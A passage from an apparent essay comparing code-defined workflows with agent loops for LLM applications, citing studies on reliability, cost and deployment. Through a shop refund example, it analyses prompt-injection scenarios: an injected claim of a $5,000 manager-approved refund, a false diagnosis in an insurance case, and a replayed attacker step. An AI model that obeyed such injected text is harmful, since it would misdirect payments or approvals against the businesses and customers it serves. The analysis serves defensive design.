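Qiu and colleagues tried to separate these effects on the travel benchmark. They wrote all the workflow's rules into the competing agents' prompts. The workflow still scored 37.2, while the best of the agents scored 24.5 and a simple loop 17.0. The ranking is plausible, because code can block a second booking at the same restaurant, whereas a model has to apply the rule each time. The scores are hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues define them as the average share of rules that a plan satisfies, but by that definition the simple loop's results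 on the full benchmark give a score of about 62.

When a server at Alibaba runs out of memory, engineers may save a copy of its memory for diagnosis, which briefly freezes the server. The workflow's code blocks this while the server is still handling users' requests. Such copies interrupted live servers about six times a quarter before Alibaba added this check, and never afterwards. None of these comparisons included an attacker, so they measure only reliability and cost.

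### What companies had deployed by late 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey and interviews conducted between April and November 2025. The survey received 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot, and the interviews were with the teams behind 20 deployed systems. In 16 of those 20, people had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automated checks.

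That 80% comes from the interviews, and even a random sample of 20 would be compatible with a true share from 56% to 94%. Pan and colleagues found teams through their own professional contacts and further introductions, so the sample was not random, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This limits how far an agent can go alone, but the model in an agent loop still chooses the steps up to that point.

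The 16 systems were also less fixed than the word "workflow" may suggest. One handles insurance approvals by looking up the coverage, reviewing the medical need and identifying risks, always in that order, but an agent chooses its own steps within each stage. An injection in a medical record could not make the system skip the medical review, but it might change what the agent does during the review.

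The teams chose this structure mainly for control and reliability. They told interviewers that they currently put quality ahead of security and relied on the general design for protection, for example by giving an agent read-only access. Just over half of the surveyed systems serve a company's own employees, so fewer strangers can type to them directly. But 69% retrieve confidential data, and an assistant used only by employees may still read emails from strangers.

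### Programs that a model writes in advance

Writing a workflow takes a programmer's time, but a model can do much of the work during development. The resulting program can go through tests and human review before it runs thousands of times. CaMeL's planner also writes a program, but it writes a new one for every request, and that program runs immediately.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the company XY.AI Labs. A developer specifies the task, and a model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines that fits into a tested template. The system then checks the code for security flaws and syntax errors, runs it in a sandbox, and compares its output with known correct answers. If the code fails a check, the model tries again.

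On 400 tasks that involve choosing a function and its arguments, 384 programs (96%) gave correct results, and the checks caught the other 16 before deployment. Writing a program used 9,600 tokens, while asking a model directly used 552 tokens each time. The program therefore pays for itself after

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 runs,

and uses about 57 times fewer tokens over 1,000 runs. A task that comes up only once or twice is cheaper to give to a model.

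Code alone did poorly on messy input. On 5,680 scanned invoices, a program that searched for text patterns found 20.3% of the key fields. A program that followed fixed steps and made small model calls to extract the fields found 80.0%, the same share as a model working without the fixed steps. Trooskens and colleagues recommend this mix of code and model calls for most business processes, and agents for tasks whose steps nobody can determine in advance.

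If no model runs in the finished program, an injection in the data has no model to influence. The main principle of the data analysis design in *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) is that the model writes the analysis code but never receives the data. Automatic checks are no substitute for a review, since the security check of Trooskens and colleagues missed 5 of 20 deliberately unsafe programs.

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and improve workflows for eight of their tasks. The best method averaged 76%, compared with 55% for human-written workflows. The comparison probably overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the best of several versions using the same data on which they reported its score. On three tasks, the model wrote programs that solved the problem without any model calls. Some of these programs had hundreds of steps, which makes them harder for a person to review.

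*Good to Go* (2026) proposes that an agent perform a recurring scheduled task, such as checking a system every half hour, only once. The program records the agent's steps and replays them from then on. The paper's title claims a 99% success rate and a 99% saving in tokens. If the agent reads a hostile page during the first run and follows its instructions, the program will repeat the attacker's step in every later run.

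### The case for letting the model choose

Every fixed step in a workflow reflects what a programmer knew about the task and the models of the time. When a better model comes out, an agent loop can use its new abilities immediately, while a workflow still follows the same steps. A workflow also fails, or has to call a person, when a case arises that its programmer did not foresee. Such cases are more common when customers are more varied.

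Some of the evidence suggests that stronger models need less scaffolding in code. On the travel benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4, Qiu and colleagues' workflow scored about 18 percentage points higher than ATLAS, Google's system of cooperating agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model on this test, both systems improved and the lead shrank to five points. Nemotron-Cascade dropped part of Agentless's step-by-step search so that the model could spend more of its reasoning on the repair. The software company PromptLayer argues that models are now good enough that teams no longer need elaborate scaffolding, but it gives no measurements.

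Some developers who have waited for better models are not convinced. In the online discussion of Suh's essay, one described a testing agent that had to process about 200 requirements files. For a long time, the team tried to find a prompt that would make the model manage the list itself, although a loop over the files takes only a few lines of code.

Dex expects the balance between model control and code control to shift gradually. As models become reliable over longer tasks, a developer can give each agent a larger part of the program and keep the rest in code. This lets the developer benefit from better models without depending on abilities the models don't yet have.

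The argument that better models need less code applies to steps that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as a prescribed order for searching files, but much less to steps that limit what the program may do. A shop also sets a refund limit for its human staff, and would not remove it just because they became more skilled. Better models may also resist injections better, which would make an agent loop acceptable in more products. But a developer can remove the instructions about how to work and still keep the limits on payments.

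### A refund request in five steps

Suppose an online shop wants to handle refund requests automatically. A customer who has logged in writes that a $60 kettle arrived damaged. The message also contains a sentence saying that a manager has approved a refund of $5,000 to a different card. The customer may have written that sentence, or may have pasted in text from somebody else. The program could be:

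```
1  form = model("Fill in the form", message, RefundForm)
2  order = orders.find(customer=login.id, number=form.order_number)
3  decision = check(order)          # "pay", "refuse" or "ask a person"
4  reply = model("Write a short reply", decision, form.reason)
5  if decision == "pay": payments.refund(order)
6  send(login.email, reply)
```

The form has two fields, an order number and a reason from a list of four (damaged, wrong item, late, changed mind). The check in line 3 uses the shop's own records. It approves a refund if the order arrived within the last 30 days, cost no more than $100, and has not had a refund before. Larger claims go to a person.

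| Step | Who does it | The worst that injected text can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Model | Name another of this customer's orders, or give a false reason |
| Find the order | Code | Nothing beyond the false order number, because the search covers only this customer's orders |
| Check eligibility and the limit | Code | Nothing beyond having the wrong order checked |
| Draft the reply | Model | Make the reply mention the wrong reason |
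| Pay | Code | Have the shop refund the wrong eligible order, to the card that paid for it |

The $5,000 has no effect because the form has no field for an amount or a card. Line 5 takes both from the order record. A dishonest customer gains nothing from the injection, since they could ask for a refund on the other order without it.

The protection weakens if the decision depends on the reason the customer gives. Suppose the shop accepts damaged goods after the 30 days have passed. Code would still make the decision, but anyone could get a late refund by writing that the item was damaged. The shop could guard against this by asking for the kettle back before paying. The insurance approval example in *Compiled AI* has the same weakness. A model reads a patient's medical record and fills in four fields, and code approves the drug if one of them reports type 2 diabetes. Code sends an impossible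 blood-sugar value to a person, but if hostile text made the model report a believable false diagnosis, code would approve the drug.

The reply involves a choice between safety and usefulness. In line 4, the model receives only the decision and the reason, so the sentence about the manager never reaches it, but it also cannot answer a question about the warranty that the customer asked in the same message. If the shop gives it the whole message, injected text can make the reply say anything, including a promise of $5,000 or a link to a fraudulent website. The reply goes only to the customer, who might publish it or, if a stranger wrote the injection, be deceived by it. The shop could reduce the danger by having code write the sentence about the amount and remove any links.

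The limits also have to apply to the total across many requests. A maximum of $100 per order still allows 1,000 dishonest customers to take $100,000, so the program needs a daily limit above which a person reviews the claims.

An agent could handle the conversation with almost the same protection for the shop's money. Anthropic considers customer support well suited to agents and says that actions such as refunds "can be handled programmatically". If the agent's refund tool accepts only an order number and runs lines 2, 3 and 5 itself, nothing in the message can raise the amount or change the card. If the tool accepts any amount and any card, the sentence about the manager could lead the agent to pay out $5,000. Kumar and colleagues found that in retail customer service, the loop completed more tasks than the workflow, by four percentage points, but cost about 50% more, so a shop might reasonably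 choose either.

### Which steps to leave to a model

The refund example suggests a test for each step a developer might give to a model. The developer assumes that an attacker writes the step's output and lists everything the program could do with it. If the business could tolerate the worst outcome, a model can do the step. Otherwise, the developer can allow fewer outputs, have code get the fact it needs from a record that outsiders cannot change, or ask a person to decide.

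Reading the refund message passes this test because the worst result is a refund on the wrong eligible order. Setting the refund amount fails, and so does reading the diagnosis in the insurance example, unless a person confirms the diagnosis or the insurer has its own reliable record of it. The developer doesn't have to repeat the test for each new model, but does have to redo the list when a tool or a later step changes. The list should include the case where the attacker controls several model steps at once.

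A step that passes the security test may still be too unreliable to use. A model that misreads one order number in 20 could do little harm in an attack, but it would annoy many customers. The developer has to measure reliability separately, on ordinary messages.

For an agent loop, the list covers every sequence of tool calls the program allows, with any arguments. An agent passes if it can only search the shop's public help pages and answer the customer, and the shop can tolerate a bad answer. The calendar assistant fails if it can read the whole mailbox and write to anyone.
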